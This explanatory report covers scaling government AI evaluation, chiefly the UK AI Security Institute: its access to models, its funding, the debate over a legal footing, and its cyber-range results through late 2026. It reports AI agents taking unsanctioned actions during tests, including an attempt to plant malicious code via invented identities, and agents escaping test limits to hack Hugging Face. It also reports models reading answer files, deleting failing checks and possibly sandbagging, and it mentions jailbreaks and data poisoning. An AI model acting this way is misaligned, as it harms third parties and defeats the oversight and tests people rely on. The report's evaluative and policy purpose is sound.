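# Scaling government AI evaluation from research and prototypes to routine assurance

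## What separates a research test from routine government assurance

Government AI evaluation is the testing of advanced AI models by public bodies or their contractors. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Testers want to know what a model can do, such as find flaws in software or help with dangerous chemistry, and how it behaves when someone tries to misuse it. Several governments now have teams that can run these tests, but most of the work is still research. A few specialists negotiate access with a developer, build or adapt a test for that model, and write up their findings. An official who must decide by a fixed date whether an agency may use a model needs a more dependable process.

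The public bodies in this field have very different powers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the British government with the largest government testing team. Its counterpart in the US Commerce Department (the US centre for short) began as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has been CAISSI since autumn 2026. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. NIST's *AI Test, Evaluation, Validation and Verification (TEVV)* dates the agency's testing record back to fingerprint-matching systems in the late 1960s. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that NIST also runs a newer programme that scores models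 on data hidden from their developers. The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets the rules that US agencies follow when they buy and test AI. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, makes AI services for the public pass a safety test. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority publishes testing guides and works with private testing firms.

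Nine countries and the European Union also work on common methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Best Practice* (2026) is the network's guide for outside testers.

### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. Developers keep most frontier models on computers they control, so a tester has to ask them for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes black-box access as typical of outside evaluations, meaning the tester can send the model questions and read the replies but cannot look inside. Someone measuring a capability would rather have a version with its safeguards turned down, because a refusal doesn't show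 whether the model could have done the task. Developers grant access to such a version through one-off contracts, and they can influence when the test happens, what it covers and what the tester may publish.

The International Network advises testers to write down what they want to measure before they choose anything, and then to check that the tasks measure it. Many public test sets fail for other reasons. The best models may all score near the top, or the answers may have leaked into training data.

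The next step is elicitation, which means choosing the prompts, tools and computing budget that let a test show what the model can do. A poor prompt or a low computing limit can make a strong model look weak. Tuning the prompt on the same tasks that supply the final score can inflate the result, and the Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its rule of thumb is to keep a handful of tasks for a first look, use 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and leave the other 20 to 30 per cent untouched until the final run.

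In that run, the model attempts each task several times because its answers vary even with the randomness setting at zero. Each attempt leaves a log, or transcript. An AI agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps by itself. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's log into three parts: what the agent received, what it did at each step, and what it submitted, along with how the grader scored it. Gaps in the log are the most common obstacle to any later check.

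People then have to read the transcripts, or a good sample of them. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes staff from UK AISI and the US centre, describes a test where this mattered. Agents tried 40 hacking puzzles ten times each, 400 attempts in all, and scored unexpectedly low. The transcripts showed agents declining key steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway. Anyone who looked only at the scores would probably have mistaken some of this unwillingness for lack of skill. A search for words like "sorry" caught only some of the refusals, because models phrase them in many ways. So the team had a second model sort whole transcripts into four grades of refusal and checked its labels against a researcher's. The two agreed 99 per cent of the time.

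Test scores can also overstate a model's abilities, because models sometimes look up answers online, delete the checks they are failing, or find a solution file left in the test environment. A sound report therefore gives the score with its margin of uncertainty, the exact model version and settings, the state of the safeguards, and any sign that the model recognised it was being tested.

### Evaluation, assurance and audit

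All of that produces a result, but it does not yet give someone outside the test grounds to trust it. Assurance is checked evidence, produced by a set procedure, that lets someone else rely on a claim about a system.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assurance from audit, two terms that people often use interchangeably. It draws on business accounting, where an audit checks a firm's records and assurance also examines how the firm produces them. An audit of an AI system examines its outputs, mostly after deployment, to find failures to comply. Assurance also examines the process behind those outputs, continues throughout the system's life, and is meant to help the builders improve. An audit can be one part of assurance.

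The first two contrasts matter a lot for governments, because an official who relies on a test score also relies on how the testers got it and on its still being true next month. The third fits less well, because a regulator with the power to fine a company cannot promise to be only constructive. The terms are also not used consistently. Brundage and colleagues include continuous monitoring and a review of the developer's internal processes in what they call a frontier AI audit, while Kim and colleagues would classify these as assurance.

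Repeatability means that the same team gets the same result when it runs the same test again. Reproducibility means that a different team gets the same result by following the same written method. A test can easily be repeatable without being reproducible if only one researcher knows half of the method and hasn't written it down. Accreditation is formal recognition, by an authority, that a testing body is competent to carry out a given test.

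Routine assurance follows a schedule and a written method, does not depend on particular staff, and produces results that are used to make a decision.

### One test at three stages

In a hypothetical research test, a researcher at a government institute wants to know whether AI models can find security flaws in the software that runs water pumps. She writes sixty small control programs, plants one flaw in each, and asks a model to find it.

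At first the test is a script on her laptop, and it stops if she goes on leave. She reaches the model through the same paid interface as any customer, rewords the prompt whenever the model seems to misread it, and after two days has a score of 33 out of 60. This is good research, and it shows that the question deserves more work. But she tuned the prompt on the same sixty programs that produced the score, so the score is probably too high, and nobody can say by how much. Following the Network's rule of thumb would have left her only 12 to 18 programs for the final run, which is weak evidence for ranking two good models.

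Then a developer offers the institute three weeks with one unreleased model, and the script has to become a prototype. She needs a written method that specifies which programs to test, what prompt to use, how many attempts to allow, and what counts as a find. She also needs version control, which records every change to the code, so that she can trace any score to the code that produced it. A colleague has to learn to run the test from the document alone, and any question he has to ask her shows that something is missing from it. Access now has to be secure for both sides, because the developer wants to keep its model secret and the institute wants to keep its answers out of the next round of training. She and her colleague read transcripts, find eleven runs in which the model had opened a stray answer file, and repeat those runs. The developer gets a private report two days before launch.

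A prototype can stall after it has worked once. NIST's pilot of a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI tested seven applications from five organisations, using 51 people who attacked the systems, 19 who tried them as ordinary users, and more than 1,500 expert annotations. NIST's November 2025 report on the pilot set out plans for further rounds, but *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) found no public evidence that anyone was pursuing them. Two of the NIST report's eight authors had already left the agency.

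A service has to produce the pump report for every model from every developer, by a date someone else sets. Suppose the limit is ten working days, two models arrive in the same week, one of them from a company that has never dealt with the institute, and the researcher who wrote the test has left for a job in industry. The institute now needs access terms that it agreed with developers long before, several trained operators, and a stock of fresh programs to replace those that have leaked. It also needs a rule for what to report if the connection fails on day six, and a quality check by someone who did not run the test and can hold a result back. Most importantly, it needs a named official who acts on the result, because otherwise it is only publishing research on a schedule. That official can delay a purchase or demand a fix, and has to record the choice.

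There is a reasonable case against rushing into routine assurance, because the methods are young. A government that fixes on one too early may spend years running a test that no longer measures anything useful. When the US centre released a draft guide for comment in January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Another draft followed in August. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American standards body, describes it as a four-stage framework for organisations that design their own tests. The Network's guide covers only ready-made tests with automatic grading, and leaves the special problems of testing agents, attacks on safeguards and the interpretation of results to others.

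The objection applies to the tasks but less to the procedure, because an institute can set fixed rules for who runs a test, who checks it and who receives the result, and still replace the sixty programs every few months under a new version number.

### What car crash tests get right, and where the comparison fails

Car crash testing is a useful example of routine assurance. A laboratory drives a car into a barrier at a set speed, with instrumented dummies in the seats, following a protocol that the manufacturer could read beforehand. A second laboratory with the same barrier and dummies should get nearly the same numbers. Buyers and regulators use the result without knowing who ran the test.

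AI testing differs from car crash testing in two ways that make it harder. First, a language model, unlike a car, may behave differently because it is being tested. The Network warns that this can happen when something in the input suggests a test, and that a model that doesn't mention the test may still have detected it. Second, publishing the protocol is good practice in crash testing but can spoil an AI test, both by giving the model such cues and by putting the answers into training data.

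Crash test results also stay useful for years, because the cars on sale match the one that was tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. Even an unchanged model may have materially different abilities at two hosting companies if they run it with different memory limits or numerical precision. An AI testing service therefore has to keep updating its tests and give every result an expiry date.

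### Four requirements

Ho and colleagues name independence and resourcing as the central obstacles to serious evaluation in government. For frontier models, it helps to split these into people, money, institutional arrangements and infrastructure. A shortage of any one can stop a service, even if the other three are plentiful.

*People* means enough trained evaluators that one resignation does not end a test. Current staffing is low. The US Treasury has more than 100,000 employees, but fewer than five work full-time on evaluation of any kind, not just of AI.

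*Money* has to recur, because tests become less useful over time and each model brings new computing costs. A commission whose work led to the US Evidence Act of 2018 recommended letting agencies reserve a small share of programme budgets for evaluation. Congress left this out of the Act and told agencies to use existing procedures. The Network leaves open the technical question of which steps of a sound evaluation a tester may skip when there isn't enough money for all of them.

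*Institutional arrangements* are the rules that give testers access, protect them from pressure, set the deadline and require someone to respond. Their legal basis matters as much as their content. The most concrete US requirements for testing AI in government come from executive orders and White House memos, and as Ho and colleagues point out, each new administration can rewrite them.

*Infrastructure* is the isolated computers, versioned code, private tasks and complete logs that let a different person run the same test next month. A simple check is to ask an institute to rerun last year's test on last year's model. If the developer has withdrawn the model or nobody can find the old settings, no one can tell whether a higher score this year comes from a better model or a changed test.

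## The UK AI Security Institute: the largest government testing team

UK AISI began as a small expert task force on advanced AI, for which the British government set aside £100 million in April 2023. That November, around the time of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the task force into a permanent institute. In the founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers wrote that the ability to build powerful systems had outpaced the ability to make them safe, and that the first step was to understand what such systems can do.

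The AI Security Institute's technical team had more than 30 researchers by May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year.

In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), the institute's director, linked its change of name in February 2025 to a clearer and more focused remit. Beaumont lists tests covering hacking, chemistry and biology, attacks on a model's safeguards, and whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but none covering discrimination or privacy. Those harms are the main subject of *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which found that many regulators handle parts of the problem but no single body coordinates them. A department that wants to know whether a model treats benefit claimants fairly would probably have to ask another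 organisation.

The institute comes closer to meeting the requirement for money than the other three. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, pledged it £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. At £66 million a year, that would last a little over three and a half years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million on 24 October 2026. The Treasury did not say how many years this money covers, although it gave an annual figure for work on AI and jobs in the same package. Over three years the new money would raise the institute's annual budget by £40 million, or about 60 per cent, and over five years by £24 million, or about 36 per cent.

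The Treasury wants the £120 million to pay for testing new systems and developing technical standards. Standards are a step towards routine assurance, but the announcement does not commit the institute to testing specific models by specific dates, so the institute could spend all the money on research.

Staffing is harder to judge from outside. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government for less than private-sector pay, and warn against spreading them across too much work. The leadership has changed quickly. Beaumont had been there only a few months in December 2025, and by September 2026 Henry de Zoete was director. Unlike most government evaluation offices, the team of more than 100 can lose a few people and carry on, but the headcount doesn't show how many of its tests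 still depend on one person.

### How the institute gets models, and what it tests

The institute has no legal power to make developers provide models for testing. At the Bletchley Park summit, leading developers voluntarily agreed to let governments test models before release, and the British government has since signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere. Beaumont notes that they all include commitments to work with the institute. A memorandum of understanding records what both sides intend to do, and normally neither can enforce it in court. A separate partnership with Google DeepMind began in November 2025 and provides for shared data and joint publications.

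The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving the institute recent "core frontier models" before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The statement covers only those three companies, and only the models that count as core. Many capable models come from elsewhere, including Chinese developers that publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The institute can test open-weight models without permission, but only after their release.

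The topics the institute tests have stayed fairly stable. In April 2024 it tested publicly available models on cyber attack, chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. In 2025 it deepened the cyber, chemical and biological tests and added harder questions about behaviour. One new set of tasks looks for early signs that a model could copy itself to other computers, and other work tries to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The institute also ran a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, published in *Science*.

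Routine testing is easier when the subjects tested stay the same, because results are then roughly comparable from year to year. Many of the newer projects are still research. For example, researchers have not yet agreed on a method for detecting sandbagging, where a model hides its ability, so a fixed yearly test for it would be premature.

Testing agents also creates risks. Between 25 and 28 July 2026 the institute ran 122 cyber tests of agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 of those runs, about 8 per cent, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, and Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In the worst case, eWeek reports, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve the change. The attempt failed, and the institute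 found no harm to anyone from the runs.

The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters for cyber misuse, so the 8 per cent isn't an estimate of what ordinary customers would see. It does matter for infrastructure, because a laboratory that runs a few such tests can have a specialist watch each one, but a service that runs them every week needs barriers that work without supervision.

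### Who receives the results

The institute's work has its clearest effect through developers, who hear its findings first and can fix any weakness they learn of before launch. In 2025 it attacked the biological safeguards of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from end to end and found dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards across many different requests. Narayan told Computer Weekly that the purpose is to find vulnerabilities and fix them before the systems are in wide use.

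Government departments receive briefings and take part in exercises. Beaumont mentions several exercises with national security bodies, meant to help officials plan for new capabilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. Narayan told MPs and peers in February 2026 that the institute also talks to Ofcom, the communications regulator.

The institute first published its public *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, based on two years of its own tests. The report found that models were quickly becoming more capable in hacking, biology, chemistry and software engineering, and that safeguards were improving. These findings are useful to a minister deciding whether to worry about AI and cyber crime, but less useful to an official deciding whether a department should adopt a particular model next month, because the official needs results for the specific version and setting.

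A test result doesn't oblige anyone to act in any of these cases. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the transcript of Narayan's February session, shows this gap. Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked which British regulators could block an AI system if someone had identified a serious risk before deployment. Narayan's main example was the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions for decisions that computers make without a person. He said most other regulators check whether a company has complied after the product is out. If the institute found something alarming in an unreleased model, it could tell the developer and ministers, but the developer could still release the model if it disagreed.

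### Thirty models in two years

By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models in about two years, or roughly 15 a year. Developers now release models much faster than that. On 22 September 2026 alone, Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models. On 18 November Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, as the independent tester Artificial Analysis noted. At that pace, a single developer would release about 30 models a year, about as many as the institute tested from all developers in its first two years.

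More frequent releases mean that a testing team has more models to test at once. If each test takes three weeks, which is only an assumption, a team that tests 15 models a year has on average 15 × 3/52, or roughly 0.9 models, under test at any time. If three developers each release four models every seven weeks, the average rises to 3 × 4/7 × 3, or just over five. Peaks would be higher because launches tend to bunch together, as they did on 22 September. A team organised around one model at a time would need several crews, each with its own computers and people to read transcripts.

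This comparison probably overstates the problem. The institute has far more staff than it had in 2024, so its past rate is a poor guide to what it could do now. Many new releases are cheaper or smaller versions of models that testers already know, and a short check might be enough for those. The count of 30 isn't very informative either, because a two-day examination and a month-long one count the same.

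Still, someone has to decide which releases get the full test. If developers decide which of their models count as core, they also control how much of their output the institute sees. A routine service would need its own written rule, perhaps based on the computing power used to train the model or its score in a quick screening test. Developers would also need to disclose enough about each release for the service to apply the rule.

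### The interruption of September 2026

UK AISI can easily lose its supply of new models. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the US president on cyber security, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until US agencies had tested them. *Politico* first reported the request on 24 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had launched two days earlier, and that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute for the second time in a month.

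American officials gave two reasons. One official told *Politico* that "they're American companies" and that the policy was for the US to review every new frontier model first. The other reason, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. That concern is reasonable if a model can find unknown flaws in software, but it means British systems are secured later.

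The companies raised no objection, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which cites *Politico*. Anthropic limited the institute's access to another new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that Washington had reversed its position. American developers can now share models early without offending the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), but they still have no obligation to do so.

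Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is exactly the time between the two newspaper reports, so it may well have lasted longer. Even 17 days is long for a team that tests models in the weeks before a launch. The institute could have tested the three September models after release, as any customer can, but customers get the versions with safeguards on.

Computer Weekly reported that the Commons science committee was already worried in 2024 by accounts that some developers had not given the institute the access they had promised at Bletchley Park.

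### Should the law compel developers?

The phrase "statutory footing" can mean several things. An Act of Parliament could establish the institute and define its job, so that a minister couldn't close it without Parliament's approval. It could also require developers to hand over models for testing, or give some authority the power to delay or forbid a release. An argument against one of these measures often doesn't apply to the others.

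SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records that the government agreed to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models and to give the institute a statutory footing. The aim was to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers. In November 2026, Britain still had no such law.

Narayan has defended the present arrangement several times but has not ruled out a new one. In February 2026 he described it as a combination of the institute studying models before release and regulators enforcing the law afterwards. When Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines, which need approval before sale, Narayan replied that AI was closer to the internet. In July he accepted that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. On 23 September, the day after the three launches, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne,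 chair of the Commons business committee, that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration.

Pressure from Parliament grew over the same weeks. In July OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the incident (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

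Three days later Byrne wrote to the institute itself to complain about delays in arranging a meeting, not about access to models (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). His committee had asked in July to see the institute and waited almost two months for a reply, which proposed a date when MPs would be away. The institute did appear before the committee on 13 October, on the last panel of a session that also heard from former employees of AI companies and from four developers (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*). The episode is weak evidence on whether testing should be compulsory, but better evidence for an Act that would define the institute's duties, including a duty to report to Parliament.

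*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, praises the institute and lists ten gaps around it. These include the lack of a legal right of access to models, independent checks on developers' safety claims, and any power to restrict or halt deployment. The MPs point out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

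#### Does voluntary testing work?

The best argument for the voluntary system is its record. The institute has tested more than 30 models, the three developers that Narayan named were sharing their main models in July, and companies have fixed flaws that the institute found. Beaumont attributes the developers' cooperation to the quality of the tests, which is plausible because skilled attackers test their safeguards for free.

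But most of this record comes from times when developers had little reason to refuse. Access is harder to keep when a company wants to bring a launch forward, when a finding would embarrass it, or when a stronger government asks it to stop. The last of these happened in September 2026, and access stopped. Losing access is an inconvenience for a research programme, but an assurance service has to produce results even for models that are awkward to test. The record so far therefore supports voluntary access much better for research than for assurance.

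#### Would a legal right to models have helped in September?

It might have helped a little. The MPs acknowledge that most developers of the most advanced models are based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could still make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain. Under such a rule, an American developer would have had to delay its British launch until Washington agreed, or defy its own government.

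Neither outcome gives the institute the model on time. A delay also wouldn't protect Britain from someone abroad using the new model to attack British hospitals or banks. Once a developer anywhere has released an open-weight model, an access law can't reverse the release.

Such a law would change the bargaining. When Washington made its request in September, the companies had no legal duty to London, so they lost nothing by giving way. With such a duty, they could have told the White House that complying with its request would mean losing British sales for a while. Nobody knows whether that would have been enough, but it would have given the institute more leverage than it had.

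#### Would compulsion cost the institute its partners?

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* argues that UK AISI should not become a regulator, because this would threaten its standing as a trusted and independent technical body. A resentful developer could obey a law requiring it to provide a model and still give testers much less help than they get now, because the law can't easily force engineers to explain where they think the safeguards are weak or to help when a test breaks. Joint research, such as AISI's work with Anthropic on how small amounts of corrupted data can compromise a model, depends even more on goodwill.

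The October package included a new laboratory to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic are to support the laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits don't go to the institute, but they give the government more to lose from a quarrel with two of the companies whose models it tests.

The loss of cooperation is still only a prediction, and both known failures of access, in 2024 and 2026, happened under voluntary arrangements. The Tony Blair Institute also wanted legislation, in the form of a narrow bill that would leave technical details such as thresholds and access rules to competent authorities, so that these could change with the science. This suggests that Parliament could create a duty to provide models, another body could enforce it, and UK AISI could do the testing.

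That division would not remove the problem entirely, because developers will be more guarded with any tester whose findings go to an authority that can punish them. But the loss would be smaller than if the testers enforced the rules themselves, and the evidence so far suggests it is worth accepting in return for access that doesn't depend on the political mood in Washington. A right to test would still leave Chakrabarti's question unanswered, because somebody would also need the power to act on a bad result.

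Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest instead that the institute depend less on early access and do more to support private assurance firms and international research, work that no developer can stop. They concede that supporting assurance firms goes beyond the institute's present remit and would take a political decision. Their proposal is a sensible hedge, but it doesn't replace what was lost in September. If the institute stopped testing unreleased models, the British government would know only what the developers or the Americans chose to tell it about them.

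### The directors' letter of 29 November 2026

The institute's own directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, have cast doubt on part of the assumption that it could give a dependable answer if it had the model. The dispute over powers rests on that assumption. The directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and the institute published the letter the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs that afternoon.

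The directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They said they were highly uncertain how far this will go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. Their main conclusion was that, on the current course, AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They said they believed this but were also "highly uncertain" about it.

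According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors told Burnham that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

This is a judgement that two officials made in a letter to a prime minister, not a set of test results. The institute has also just won £120 million, which gives it some interest in stressing the danger. But a body that hoped to sell its seal of approval would be unlikely to volunteer that the methods behind a safe model may stop working. The judgement also fits the institute's experience, since its staff keep finding jailbreaks in leading developers' safeguards.

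The directors were writing about techniques for keeping models safe, not techniques for testing them. The institute can still measure a great deal about a model, such as how often it completes a certain hacking task or how many hours skilled attackers need to get past its safeguards. Another team could check these results, and an official could rely on them for the version tested.

A claim that a model is safe is much harder to support. Testers can show that safeguards fail by finding one way past them, but if they find none in three weeks, someone with three months still might. A low score on a dangerous task is also ambiguous, because the model may be sandbagging. Given the directors' warning, good results on this year's models are weak evidence about next year's. So the institute could honestly certify today only what a given version did under stated conditions, against a stated amount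 of effort. A minister who wanted a simple yes or no would have to make that judgement themselves.

Burnham responded by proposing four principles for an agreement among the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. One is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing their risks, and he suggested that those experts might work inside the AI companies (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Testers inside a company could examine models months before launch, when there's still time to change them, and could see how the company uses its strongest models internally.

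They would also depend on their host for what they could see and publish. Byrne raised this at the hearing, telling Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He asked whether the companies would really accept the principles. Burnham answered that he had been talking to them directly and that some people in the industry had asked governments to step in.

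## Cyber test networks: what it takes to run the same test on every new model

In its hardest tests, UK AISI puts a model inside a simulated company network and tells it to break in. UK AISI calls such a network a cyber range. Experts arrange its computers, services and weaknesses so that an attacker has to complete a long chain of steps. Trying a range on one model is research, but running it on one model after another and giving officials comparable numbers takes a lot of equipment beyond the range itself.

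### The equipment around the network

Many of UK AISI's tests run on *Inspect*, a software framework the institute released to the public in 2024. Its documentation describes a test as a set of separate components. The dataset holds the tasks, which in the hypothetical water-pump test would be the sixty control programs. The solver is the procedure for putting a task to the model, including the prompt and the number of turns. Tools are whatever the model may use during the task, such as a command line. The scorer checks the answer, either against a known solution or by having a second model grade it. A tester can swap in a new model without changing these components, so a colleague can run the same test next month from the same files.

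The Last Ones, the institute's cyber range, is a small company network with 32 steps. Testers can count either the steps a model completes or the runs in which it takes over the whole network. Before April 2026 every model would have scored zero on full takeovers, so only the step count showed that models were improving.

Agents write and run their own commands, which nobody can vet beforehand. The institute therefore runs the commands in a sandbox, which UK AISI describes as an isolated environment that limits the model's access to outside systems and data. One of AISI's add-ons for Inspect builds the sandbox from virtual machines, which are complete simulated computers with their own operating systems. Sandboxes also make tests easier to repeat, because testers can start every run from a fresh copy, so nothing an agent breaks in one run affects the next.

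Inspect keeps a log of each run, but an agent that works for fifteen hours produces far more text than anyone can read closely, so reviewers use search tools such as Inspect Scout, which analyses transcripts in bulk. Another tool, Transect, helps them follow an agent's work, choose which parts to examine, and check their interpretation against the transcript.

On 18 June 2026 the institute published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of this equipment. UK AISI says that every team attempting serious evaluation has had to develop much of it from scratch. The Playbook has five layers:

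| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | Runs the tests themselves, using Inspect |
| Isolate | Contains the agents, with stronger barriers for riskier work |
| Connect | Sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, so that the institute can audit the calls and control spending |
| Run | Gives each researcher a machine, data and computing power |
| Scale | Hosts the largest open-weight models on supercomputers |

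The Scale layer affects whether a test can be repeated, because an institute can rerun last year's test on an open-weight model it hosts itself but not on a closed model that the developer has withdrawn.

Other testers have adopted Inspect. Apollo Research, a private safety laboratory, dropped its own framework for Inspect after a three-month trial, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, built its testing platform on Inspect. These examples come from the institute's own announcement, but replacing working software takes a lot of work, so Apollo's decision is good evidence that Inspect is useful. The institute also presented the Playbook to its foreign counterparts in Seoul in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

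Shared software removes one reason two teams might get different results. They still have to agree on the prompt, the budget and the number of runs, and they need a network to attack. If the institute published a range as freely as it publishes Inspect, it could spoil the range as a test.

### Results from March to December 2026

In March 2026 the institute reported on seven models it had tested on two ranges. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of about 15.6 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, according to LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the whole attack.

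In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It averaged 22 steps and took over the full network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Tech Jack Solutions, which drew on press coverage. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to succeed, in 2 of 10 attempts according to gentic.news and 3 of 10 according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The latter also reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts. That version was the first to beat Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. By July, The Decoder was reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed The Last Ones.

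The institute had meanwhile built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, where the designers planted a route for the attacker to find, Zero Energy has no planted route. The institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), states that its purpose is to test whether a model can discover a route by itself.

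On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, after an unrelated equipment fault cut its twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI says more time, a bigger budget or different prompts might have helped it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50.

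The models also formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its ranges.

#### The conditions of the test

The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so these results don't show what an ordinary customer could get GPT-6.2 Astra to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several other limits. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching for intruders and responding. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search through.

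The testers also made a configuration error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The models had no login credentials, but they effectively started in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The test is therefore good evidence that the models can move through a hardened network once they are partly inside, but much weaker evidence that they can get in from outside.

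The lack of defenders may matter more. Irregular, a private company that tests models' cyber skills, ran GPT-6 Astra through its own tasks in September. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100 per cent on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting software flaws. On evasion, or avoiding detection, the model scored 52 per cent, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. So a model can get much better at breaking in without getting better at avoiding detection, which Zero Energy doesn't test.

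Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with Zero Energy. The two testers may mean different things by "hardened", or the accidental head start may explain part of the difference, but nobody can tell without a common range.

### How fast a range wears out

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and models beat it the first time the institute used it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that the team had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

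The five months spent building the test matter because models keep improving in the meantime. Some news coverage compared the five months with the five hours of the fastest run, but Thesis9 rightly objects that building a test and passing it are different jobs.

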